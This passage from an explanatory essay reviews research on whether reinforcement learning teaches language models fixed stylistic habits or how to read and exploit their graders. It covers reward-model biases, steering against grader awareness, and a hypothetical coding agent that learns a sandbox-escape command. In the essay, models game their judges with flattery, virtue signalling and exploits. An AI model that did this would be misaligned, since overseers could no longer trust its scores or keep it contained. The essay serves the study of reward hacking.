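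The simplified account also assumes that nothing learned in attempts with reward-seeking improves attempts without it, or the reverse. In a real network, the same weights produce both. According to the essay, reward-seeking would win more easily if it could draw on improvements in local skills. With a simple quirk, though, reward-seeking seems just as likely to help the habit. Each time the model reasons about the judge and writes a list, training also makes lists more likely in attempts without that reasoning. The habit then catches up sooner, and the reasoning has less time to spread.

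The assumption that local skills hardly transfer is the most doubtful. As the same commenter noted, arithmetic probably transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of following instructions carefully or checking one's work. A greater variety of environments should favour any skill that helps in many of them, not only reward-seeking.

The essay doesn't test its model on real training data. It proposes experiments in which researchers would give small language models a tendency to seek reward, train them in one environment or many, and measure skill gaps and transfer directly. Højmark and colleagues have since measured reward-seeking during the training of OpenAI's o3, but one run can't show how the number of environments affects the result.

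### Variety of tasks and disagreement between graders

*Physics of RL* predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. "Diverse" could mean that the tasks differ or that their graders reward different things, and the toy model doesn't separate the two.

If one judge that likes lists scores a thousand kinds of question, a model that learns to write lists about bread can also write them about tax law. The habit transfers at least as well as reasoning about the judge, so the assumption behind critical diversity fails, and adding another thousand kinds of question doesn't restore it. If there are two judges and one marks lists down, the habit fails half the time, even on a single question about bread. What the model learns from one judge then lowers its score with the other. The essay describes transfer as helpful, so its account doesn't cover this conflict.

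Even when the grader stays the same, task variety can matter if satisfying the grader's quirk takes a different action on each task. For example, a test script that checks only a few inputs has the same weakness on every programming problem, but code written to pass its checks for a sorting problem won't pass them for a calendar problem. Understanding how the script works transfers between the two problems much better than any particular piece of code. The list quirk, by contrast, can be satisfied by the same action on every task.

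Task variety might thus encourage grader reading even when graders agree, because of the advantage grader reading has early in training. This is a weaker reason than disagreement, since the advantage lasts only until the model has learned suitable habits. When graders disagree and the prompts show which grader applies, no single habit can match grader reading, though a set of habits, each triggered by a different cue in the prompt, eventually can.

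### Starting tendencies

Mallen and Shlegeris's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers the end of training rather than the competition between motivations along the way. Models that seek reward, schemers and models with a patchwork of drives can be equally fit because they all choose the highest-scoring actions during training, though for different reasons.

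If several patterns are equally fit, reward can't determine which one the model learns. The essay calls the other influences "implicit priors". They include what the model absorbed from text before reinforcement learning and any tendency of training to favour simple or fast computations. The essay compares the process to Bayesian updating, in which reward is the evidence but the starting probabilities still affect the conclusion. The path that training takes can matter too. For example, a model that is penalised for a crude exploit early in training may never try a subtler version that would earn more reward. According to the essay, if such accidents have a large influence, comparing how fit the finished motivations are will predict little.

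Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove how starting tendencies affect an idealised version of this choice. They represent a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often it uses each one. As long as the policies don't all earn the same reward, those that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that was more common at the start gains on the other. It produces more of the successful attempts, so it receives larger updates:

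growth rate of the log ratio = (share of the first − share of the second) × (best reward − average reward)

Suppose that 10% of attempts satisfy a quirk through habit, 5% do so by reading the grader, and 85% fail. Habit then starts with a two-to-one lead. If training follows this equation, the lead grows to about seven to one when 90% of attempts succeed and more than twenty to one when 99% do, even though both responses earn the same reward throughout. Under the multiplicative rule from the list example, equal rewards would leave the ratio at two to one. How much an early lead grows therefore depends on how updates change the policy, and real language models may not match either rule.

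In one small test, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a language model to imitate three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2025 and 2026 policies supplied 15% and 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 then rewarded these two policies equally, since both answered those questions. Afterwards the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, so that policy's lead over the 2026 policy had grown from three to one in the examples to at least four to one.

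Their main experiment shows why it matters which policy training favors. They trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as either "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or "Bob", who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The researchers built these policies deliberately, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

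The research group Geodesic published toy models in 2026 that extend the argument to motives. Two patterns of thought that lead to the same actions in training produce identical learning curves, and the one that starts out more common comes to dominate. The resulting models can then behave quite differently on other tasks. Chance also matters, because real training samples a limited number of attempts. In the simulations, two equally rewarded actions that started out equally likely often ended up with unequal probabilities after a few lucky early samples.

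A head start matters less when one response gets more reward than the other. Geodesic compared honest work, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, with an exploit that always succeeded. If the exploit was rare enough at the start, the model learned honest work first but switched to the exploit with enough further training. By the same logic, even when graders vary enough that reading them gets more reward, a habit might dominate early and grader reading might overtake it only after long training. All of these simulations involve a single task, so they don't test how variety would affect the outcome.

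A pattern also has to appear in training before training can strengthen it. In the equations, even an extremely rare response grows if it earns more reward, but a real model may never produce it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models that play a puzzle game. Each obstacle has a usual tool, and when that tool keeps failing, the model should switch to another. The researchers controlled how often the models had seen this switch before reinforcement learning began.

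A run's chance of learning to switch rose with the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about ten such groups, one run in ten learned to switch; with 35, half did; and with 80, nine in ten did. A group in which every attempt gets the same score provides no training signal. When the switch was too rare, training made it rarer, because the usual tool kept earning reward elsewhere.

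If the same threshold applied to reading a grader, a model that read its grader in one attempt in 10,000, and succeeded in 80% of those attempts, would need about 440,000 attempts for an even chance of learning to do it. That is more than the 320,000 attempts in the Thinking Machines run but far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million. The true threshold could be very different, because the usual tool in the puzzle game never works on a changed obstacle, whereas a model's ordinary answers often score well without any thought about the grader.

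The puzzle models are also an example of the broad transfer that *Physics of RL* assumes. In 210 runs in which switching was rare, the model learned to switch on none of the nine tested obstacles in 138 runs and on all nine in 53. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where the model had never tried the alternative during training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training had strengthened a general skill, trying the other tool after a failure, rather than nine separate habits. The models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on the game. A language model that learned to read its grader in some tasks might likewise do so in tasks where it had never tried, but a general habit such as always writing lists could spread the same way.

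## What do controlled experiments show about training under constant and varied conditions?

In the experiments that controlled variation most tightly, which had no grader, researchers hid the physics of a simulated robot, the payoff of a slot machine or the strategy of an opponent. They changed how much the hidden variable differed between episodes. Many of these studies are about meta-learning, in which training on many tasks produces a network that can adjust to a new task without changing its weights. Adjusting to each task corresponds to reading the grader, and doing the same thing on every task corresponds to a fixed habit.

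### A robot hand and randomised physics

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a network entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. They varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and other properties from episode to episode, a technique called domain randomisation. The simulator widened the ranges as the network improved. The network never received the values of these properties, but it had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next.

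The network used that memory to adapt. Its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around four seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through an episode without changing the physics, the next flip was slower again. Flips also slowed when they changed the physics but kept the memory, and the hand failed more often than after a wipe, probably because the network was still using what it had learned about the old physics.

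To test whether variety mattered, the researchers took networks trained on a simpler task, turning a solid block, and tried to tell from each network's memory 4.8 seconds into an episode whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Variety of the training physics (entropy per property) | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.881 | 0.64 days | 68% |
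| −0.135 | 4.37 days | 75% |
| 0.126 | 13.76 days | 79% |
| 0.305 | a longer and larger run | 83% |

Networks that had seen more variety inferred more, and the increase was gradual. But they had also trained for longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of training time. The memory also held much less about some properties than others. In the cube task, the researchers could read the cube's size from it with over 80% accuracy but its mass with only 50–60%, and they suggest that mass matters less for turning a face. A model that reads its grader might likewise infer only the preferences that affect its score.

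*LocoFormer* (2025) took the same approach further with walking robots, combining extreme randomisation with a much longer memory. Its controller kept improving over several episodes even when the researchers doubled the ranges it had trained on.

### The boundary between hard-coding and adapting

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) varied the conditions one at a time, using a slot machine with two arms. The safe arm always pays nothing. The risky arm has an average payoff that is drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 for each episode and stays fixed within it. The safe arm is almost always better when the curve is narrow, but when it is wide the risky arm may be better, and a player can find out only by trying it.

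Each trial pull loses the player 1 on average, so exploring is worthwhile only if the player gains more than that over the rest of the episode. The table shows this calculation for an episode of 100 pulls, on the generous assumption that one pull reveals the risky arm's average exactly.

| Spread of the risky arm's average | Chance that it is the better arm | Value of knowing its average for the other 99 pulls |
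|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 16% | 8.2 |
| 2 | 31% | 39 |

Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best policy for each combination of spread and noise. With a spread of 0.5, the best policy is never to pull the risky arm, even though it is occasionally the better one. With a spread of 1 or 2, exploring is better unless individual payoffs are so noisy that learning the average takes too many pulls. They found a sharp boundary between exploring and not exploring, and longer episodes moved it so that exploring was better in more conditions.

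Networks with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning, fell into the same two groups. Close to the boundary, a network's group depended on chance. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, in conditions where exploring was slightly better, and some never tried the risky arm while others learned to explore. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. A single training run near such a boundary is therefore weak evidence about what the training conditions produce.

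Variation alone wasn't enough to produce adaptation. In a second experiment, an agent moved around a grid with a small reward in a fixed place and two larger rewards whose positions changed between episodes. Agents trained on short episodes walked back and forth to the small reward, while those trained on longer episodes searched for the larger ones. The positions varied just as much in both cases, but the short episodes left no time to benefit from finding the larger rewards.

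### How many tasks before a network stops memorising?

A network trained on varied values of a hidden variable can still memorise a response for each value, like the table of habits discussed earlier, instead of learning open-ended inference. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested how many values a transformer, the type of network behind language models, must be trained on before it stops relying on memorised responses.

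Each of their tasks was a hidden rule of eight numbers. The prompt gave up to 16 examples of inputs and noisy outputs, and the transformer had to predict the next output. There are two ideal ways to do this. One is to keep a list of all the rules from training and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The other is to calculate the rule directly from the examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules that never appeared in training.

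Both methods use the examples, so neither is a fixed habit. The list resembles a set of habits, each triggered by its own cue, while ridge regression is closer to working out what an unfamiliar grader wants. The experiment therefore helps compare inference with a set of habits, but not with a single fixed habit.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved as if it used the list, and it did badly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Extra training on the same rules made it rely more on the list if the number of rules was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, extra training reduced its reliance on the list and helped it solve new rules.

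Too little training on each rule doesn't explain the change. A standard run contained 128 million problems, so with 32,768 rules the transformer trained on each one about 3,900 times. The transformer didn't use the list even though it would have given a lower error on the training problems. If the same happens with graders, a model could learn to infer their preferences even where a memorised table would score slightly better.

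The threshold depended on the network as well as the tasks. A smaller transformer switched somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. When each rule had 32 numbers instead of eight, the threshold was about four times as high, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Researchers disagree about whether the switch is permanent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated the regression experiment and added two other kinds of task. They explain the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity:

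log odds of memorising = constant × (error saved by memorising) × N^(1−α) − (extra complexity of memorising)

N is the number of training steps, and α is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes the evidence build up more and more slowly. Early in training the second term dominates, so the model uses the simpler general method. Memorising fits the training tasks better, so with enough training it usually replaces the general method. A longer list of tasks is more complex, which delays the change. With only three fitted constants, the formula closely matched the transformers' predictions throughout training.

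On this account, variety mostly delays memorising. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that transformers above the threshold only move closer to the general method, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. The time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and it could become infinite if the two methods make almost the same predictions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also proposes a critical number of tasks above which a network never switches to memorising, and reports two estimates of that number that agree. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorise more readily, so large models in long training runs might memorise more grader preferences than these small transformers would suggest.

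How widely the training tasks differ matters, as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on rules drawn from one region of a sphere and varied the region's size. The transformers learned a method that worked everywhere only once the region extended about 120 degrees from its centre (180 degrees would cover the whole sphere). This angle stayed about the same as the number of dimensions changed. By analogy, a thousand judges with nearly the same taste might encourage inference less than a few dozen whose tastes differ widely.

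### Changing stability and cues separately

The algebra of fixed habits and grader reading treats the mix of graders and the reliability of cues as separate quantities. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) draws on the biology of plasticity and varies two similar quantities independently in 819 training runs.

In one of their tasks, a transformer had to label a handwritten character as 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which was the same kind as the character to be labelled. The transformer could copy that character's label or recall the answer from its weights. The researchers controlled how often the labels in the prompt were right and how often the correct answers changed during training. They then tested each network with prompts that contradicted its stored answers.

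When the correct answers changed often, the transformers relied on the prompt to the extent that its labels were reliable. This held in any setting where a character's answer flipped at least once every 40 or so of the 50,000 training steps. As the answers became permanent, the transformers shifted to recalling them, except when the prompt was always right. In that case, they kept copying from the prompt even though the answers never changed, so constancy didn't produce a stored habit.

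Ku and colleagues attribute the exception to how hard each strategy is to learn. Copying a label from the prompt is easier than memorising answers for 1,623 kinds of character, and transformers tended to learn the easier strategy first, whichever was better in the long run. When the researchers cut the number of kinds to 100, with stable answers and prompts that were right 95% of the time, the transformers instead began with memorised answers and switched to the prompt later.

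A grader's liking for lists resembles an extreme version of the 100-character case, while a weak test script that needs a different exploit for each problem is closer to the 1,623-character case. This supports the earlier argument that varied tasks can encourage grader reading even when the grader stays the same.

These transformers learned from correct answers. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a similar choice under a policy-gradient algorithm, which learns from rewards. A simple policy is given one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. The reward is 0.6 for the action that suits the context and 0.4 for the other. The context is always visible and using it doesn't reduce the reward, so a policy that uses it gets 0.6 whatever the mix of contexts. If 70% of episodes have the first context, a policy that always chooses the action suited to that context averages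 only 0.54.

Training still didn't always find the better policy. With a small penalty on large weights, the policy learned to use the context when the mix was 50:50 or 60:40, but at 70:30 or beyond it ended up strongly favouring the more common action in both contexts. Without the penalty, the policy would eventually learn to use the context at any mix, but at 80:20 it still favoured the common action in both contexts after 800,000 updates.

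The comparison of final rewards therefore overstates how easily training produces grader reading. Training has difficulty here partly because the cue is faint. The policy's inputs are 0.6 and 0.4 in one context and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, so it needs weights of about 25 to choose correctly 99% of the time from the cue alone. A constant preference of the same strength needs values of only about 2.5, so training builds it faster and the penalty on weights hardly affects it. A more obvious cue should make a lopsided mix less of an obstacle.

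### Inferring an opponent

Another player resembles a grader more than a cube or a slot machine does, because the best action depends on how someone else will respond. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

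Each agent played half its games against another agent in training and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents were not told which opponent they faced. In a separate test, an agent that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify each one during a game and switch to the best response.

Agents trained against the full mixture of opponents cooperated with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when the researchers kept the varied opponents but told each agent at the start what it was facing, including the full strategy of any fixed opponent. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents learn to identify an opponent from its play when opponents vary and the agents don't already know which one they face.

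The level of cooperation is an indirect measure of inference, though. For one of the two training algorithms, removing the fixed opponents also changed the data used before reinforcement learning, so variety wasn't the only difference. An agent that receives an opponent's strategy can still adapt to it without needing to learn from the opponent's moves.

The benefit of varied partners also appears in cooperative games. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained agents on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Agents that had trained with partners of varied ability delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode when paired with partners they had never met. Agents with the same kind of memory but only one training partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

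Too much variety can make later learning harder. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), agents that trained on more diverse tasks did better at the start of each new set of tasks. With very high diversity, however, their success on new tasks stopped improving, while they kept getting better at old tasks they no longer practised. Similarly, a model that has trained under many graders might cope well with a new grader at first but be slow to learn that grader's quirks.

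### From hidden physics to hidden graders

Across these experiments, training under constant conditions usually favours stored responses, while enough variety favours inferring the current conditions if the network has informative evidence and time to use it. A robot hand senses the cube move, a player sees each payoff, and the regression prompt contains worked examples. The finding is hard to apply to graders mainly because a language model usually gets its score only after it has finished answering. In the slot-machine experiment, this would be an episode with a single pull, where exploring can't help however much the arms vary, because no later pull can use the result.

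A model in that position can use only cues in its prompt. The handwriting task and the two-context policy come closest, since both provide the cue before the network responds, but the handwriting prompt also includes a likely answer. Few prompts show earlier answers with the current grader's marks. The amount of evidence also matters. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) trained networks to predict how simulated environments behave, and found that learning a new environment from experience within an episode required both highly varied training and a long enough context.

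Language models can learn this kind of inference through reinforcement learning when feedback is available. Chen, Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, to cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into holes. The controls were the letters A to D, and each new environment assigned them to the four directions at random. The model played several games in each environment and wrote notes for itself between them. Training raised its success rate from about 18% to 45% on a game without notes, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth game in a series. The researchers didn't train a comparison model with constant controls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needed the variation to learn to infer the controls.

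Reward also provides less information than the exact errors in the regression experiment. If a training episode supplies only about one bit, as the Thinking Machines estimate suggests, memorising thousands of graders takes far more episodes than memorising thousands of rules. A model could therefore turn to inference with fewer graders, provided it already tries inference often enough for reward to strengthen it. There is no reason to expect the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 rules to hold for graders.

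Most of the networks in these studies started with random weights and had to learn a method of inference from scratch. Pretrained language models have already been trained on text about examiners, marking schemes and unit tests. In Ku and colleagues' terms, this makes reading the grader easier to learn, so it may appear early and with less variety in training. This knowledge doesn't help with a quirk as arbitrary as a liking for goblins, and unlike the model on the frozen lake, a model facing such a grader has no practice games in which to discover the quirk.

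## What do models learn from a quirk that never changes?

Researchers have measured several lasting preferences in the reward models and language-model judges that score chat answers. It is much harder to tell whether a trained model whose writing shows the same preferences has learned a fixed habit or is adjusting its answers to its grader.

### What reward models prefer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add more of it, then rewrote the result to remove it, leaving two versions that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models and three commercial language models chose between the versions. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

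The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs, but much less often about lists than about length or jargon.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The gap between graders' and people's preferences doesn't show how strongly training will push a model towards a feature. Reward models preferred jargon more than twice as often as people did, but still in slightly under half of comparisons. A model that always added jargon would therefore gain reward only if jargon raised some scores by more than it lowered others. Lists give a model the strongest reason to form a habit, even though they hardly count as a quirk in this test because people liked them too.

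The commercial judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models slightly less often.

Some of these preferences start as mild tendencies in the human choices that reward models learn from. In a sample of the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of two answers was a list. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, note that the longer answer wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference. They trained a reward model on such data and tested it on pairs of right and wrong answers. It picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% of the time when the wrong answer was, which is worse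 than guessing.

Newer reward models have different quirks. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The oldest model barely distinguished the correct answer from the wrong one unless the correct answer was padded. Several newer models penalised the padding, sometimes so heavily that they scored the padded correct answer below the wrong one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

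All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the model favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time.

These graders all mark down answers that express doubt, so a model can score better with any of them by always sounding certain. The answer length that scores best depends on the reward model, but most training runs use the same reward model throughout, so this quirk is usually constant within a run too.

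Fein and colleagues also found that rewards rose or fell slightly as an answer's style came closer to that of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A model could hardly discover such a preference by reasoning about what graders want. But training would still reinforce phrasings that happened to score well, so the model seems more likely to learn a habit.

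### From the grader to the trained model

These studies measured graders, and a model does not necessarily learn its grader's preferences. Fein and colleagues did not test how much of each bias trained models pick up. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this for a few biases by training a small Llama model against one of the same five reward models. In some runs, they discouraged long answers by subtracting a per-token penalty from the reward.

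| Measure after training | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Its tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly either. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias shifts training pressure to another.

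The reward model gives lower scores to expressions of doubt, yet in the runs without a penalty, the model's confidence was the same after 600 steps of training against it as at the start. A constant quirk in a grader therefore doesn't always produce a matching habit.

One possible reason is that two quirks can cancel out. Lamparth and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescaled, where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose that length and confidence both follow a bell curve in the starting model's answers, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. If the grader adds *a* for each unit of length and *b* for each unit of confidence, training shifts the averages by

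- length: (a + rb) ÷ β
- confidence: (b + ra) ÷ β

Longer answers have more room for caveats, so r may be negative. With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.5, r = −0.5 and β = 1, length rises by 0.75 and confidence doesn't change, because the reward for length also favours caveats. If the developer removes the reward for length (a = 0), average length falls to 0.25 below its starting point and confidence rises by 0.5, because the grader still rewards confidence as much as before and the reward for length no longer offsets it.

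This shift requires no reasoning about the grader, because the corrected reward reinforces different answers and a habit can form around those instead. The reward also stayed constant throughout each run, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned habits or learned to track what the reward model scored highly.

Developers may not notice the substitution, because they usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers a model produces after training with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can always distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to tell the two apart.

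They also retested a published correction for length. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so a model trained with it would be exposed to this bias, which is not visible in the pooled correlation.

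Correcting the reward model itself has also had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, though by less than the margin of error. Wang and colleagues gave some training pairs more weight than others. Their reward model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when style favoured the right one.

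### A tic that survives instructions

Users recognise many recent models by verbal tics such as stock phrases, claims to be honest and frequent em dashes. Freeburg (2026) measured em dash use in *The Last Fingerprint* by asking twelve models from five companies to write essays on ten everyday topics. In a second version of the request, Freeburg asked for flowing prose without headings, bullets or other markdown.

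This instruction removed all the markdown from eleven models' writing and almost all of it from the twelfth's. Several models kept using dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words without the instruction and 9.1 with it, while Meta's two Llama models used none in either case. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even the highest rate among the models is within the human range.

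The markdown habit isn't completely fixed, since a single sentence from the user can switch it off. Continued use of em dashes after a request for prose without markdown is weaker evidence of a fixed habit than it seems, because prose allows em dashes. Freeburg also tried forbidding em dashes outright, and some models still used them, which is much better evidence of a habit.

Freeburg proposes that models learn to divide text with dashes from the large amount of markdown in their training data, and that later training on human preferences strengthens or suppresses this tendency. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words before that later training and none afterwards. The comparison covers only one model, and Freeburg didn't measure any company's graders. Wang and colleagues also consider it plausible that biased reward models contribute to the tics of leading models,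 but they didn't test this.

### The argument from a uniform judge

Verbal tics may be fixed habits because developers probably apply their judges of style widely. A test script is specific to its programming problem, but a judge of tone or honesty can score almost any conversation. Such a judge rewards the same things whatever the prompt, as when every grader rewards lists, so a habit is enough to earn the reward.

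Suppose a coding agent was trained in sandboxes (closed-off computers in which an agent works) that all had the same security hole, and one particular command always exploited it. The agent might learn to type that command without learning anything general about escaping from sandboxes. On a customer's machine, it would begin each session with the command, which would fail because it refers to a folder that doesn't exist there. The agent would try it again later between stretches of useful work. This would be irritating, but the agent couldn't escape from a sandbox with a different flaw.

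Users describe something similar in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. After a user convinces it that one of its stylistic tricks doesn't work on them, the model can explain accurately why the trick fails, adding details the user didn't supply, and still keep using it. If it were adapting its style to please that user, it would probably stop.

The trick may have become separated from its purpose because of the judge's instructions. Someone writing a rubric might want users to trust the model, and might expect them to do so if it mentions its own care and honesty. The judge then checks only for those mentions, so training rewards them even when they make the user trust the model less.

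The argument depends on assumptions about how the judges work, which outsiders can't inspect. It also doesn't easily explain why models stop at simple tricks. If a few phrases earned full marks, training would give models little reason to answer the question well, so the judges must also reward substance. The phrases alone therefore don't earn the highest score, and a model optimizing for score might try more elaborate ways of influencing the judge. Users haven't reported such attempts in ordinary conversation. Perhaps the judges are too hard to manipulate in other ways, or perhaps training never produced an attempt that it could reinforce.

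### Weakening the representation of a grader

The most direct evidence about what causes such habits comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The researchers looked for internal activity that represents being graded, then weakened it to see whether the model's style changed. They ran the experiment on another version of the model, which differed from the final Mythos 5 in ways Anthropic considers important.

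The researchers recorded the network's activity as it finished reading "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared it with its activity after three similar prompts. One added that the assistant was in a training environment and would be graded, one that it was exploiting its language-model judge, and one that it was using a style that exploits the judge. Each comparison gave a vector, a direction in the network's activity that roughly corresponds to the added idea. As a control, they made another vector from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

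While the model worked on coding tasks, they used these vectors to suppress the corresponding activity at every layer of the network, a technique called steering. They kept the intervention weak enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. The tasks were a random sample of those in which Anthropic saw a high risk of models exploiting a language-model grader. The researchers measured three habits in the text that the model addressed to users:

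- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- "virtue signalling" about its own conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering against awareness of the grader made these behaviours less common. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behaviour, and the vector for using a style that exploits the judge lowered it most. Anthropic gives no figure for either drop, so the habits may have weakened slightly or nearly disappeared. The steering mainly affected how the model presented its work. The researchers noticed little change in the content of its solutions or its approach to them, though they didn't measure this.

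The drop in reward supports the suspicion that graders had been encouraging these habits. It also shows that quirks differ between graders. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested marked down expressions of doubt, whereas Anthropic's graders apparently rewarded a model for flagging choices it was unsure about, at least minor ones.

In a second experiment, Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, with more realistic requests and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The same habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of the grader decreased only modestly. The training prompts must therefore also encourage these habits in ways that don't depend on awareness of the grader, as we would expect if the habits were partly cue-bound.

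### Two readings of the steering result

One interpretation is that the model represents its grader internally and uses that representation to decide how to write. If the tics were completely independent of this representation, weakening it should not have changed them. Measurements during training are compatible with this interpretation. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words, and found that awareness of graders increased over training in the high-risk tasks. Some translations described the model considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

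The other reading is that the tics are still habits, even though steering can weaken them. Steering made the model pay less attention to its judge but gave it no new information about what the judge wanted. Someone who holds this view would expect a model pursuing a judge's approval to change its methods. If the judge wanted users to think the model virtuous and this user found virtue signalling off-putting, the model would try something else. In the experiment, the model did less of the same thing.

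A model's internal sense of being graded could trigger a habit just as any other cue could. The model might have learned to announce its honesty whenever it recognises a graded coding task, without representing how the grader judges these announcements. Removing the cue would then weaken the habit. Most of the awareness that Anthropic detected was passive in this way, a belief that a grader exists with no sign of planning around it.

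The vectors might also have captured the general idea of chatbots that write to please language-model judges, rather than the model's beliefs about its own grader. Two of the three came from prompts about exploiting such a judge, and the internet has many complaints about these chatbots. Suppressing that idea might make the model avoid a style it associates with them, regardless of what caused the style.

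If a user can't talk Claude Fable 5 out of a tic, that doesn't show that the model ignores what its grader wants. Suppose the grader gives a mark whenever the model mentions its honesty, however the user reacts. A model that tracked this grader perfectly would keep mentioning its honesty after the user complained, because the complaint doesn't change the mark. It could even explain why the remark annoys the user and still make it. A lack of adaptive behaviour doesn't show that a model ignores its grader either, because the best way to satisfy a grader that never changes is to keep doing the same thing.

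The table compares four policies that all lead a model to use a rewarded phrase in training and shows how each should respond to a change.

| Change | Fixed habit | Habit cued by signs of grading | Reading a grader that checks only for the phrase | Reading a grader that checks whether the user is pleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user objects to the phrase | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
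| Steering weakens the sense of being graded | Continues | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
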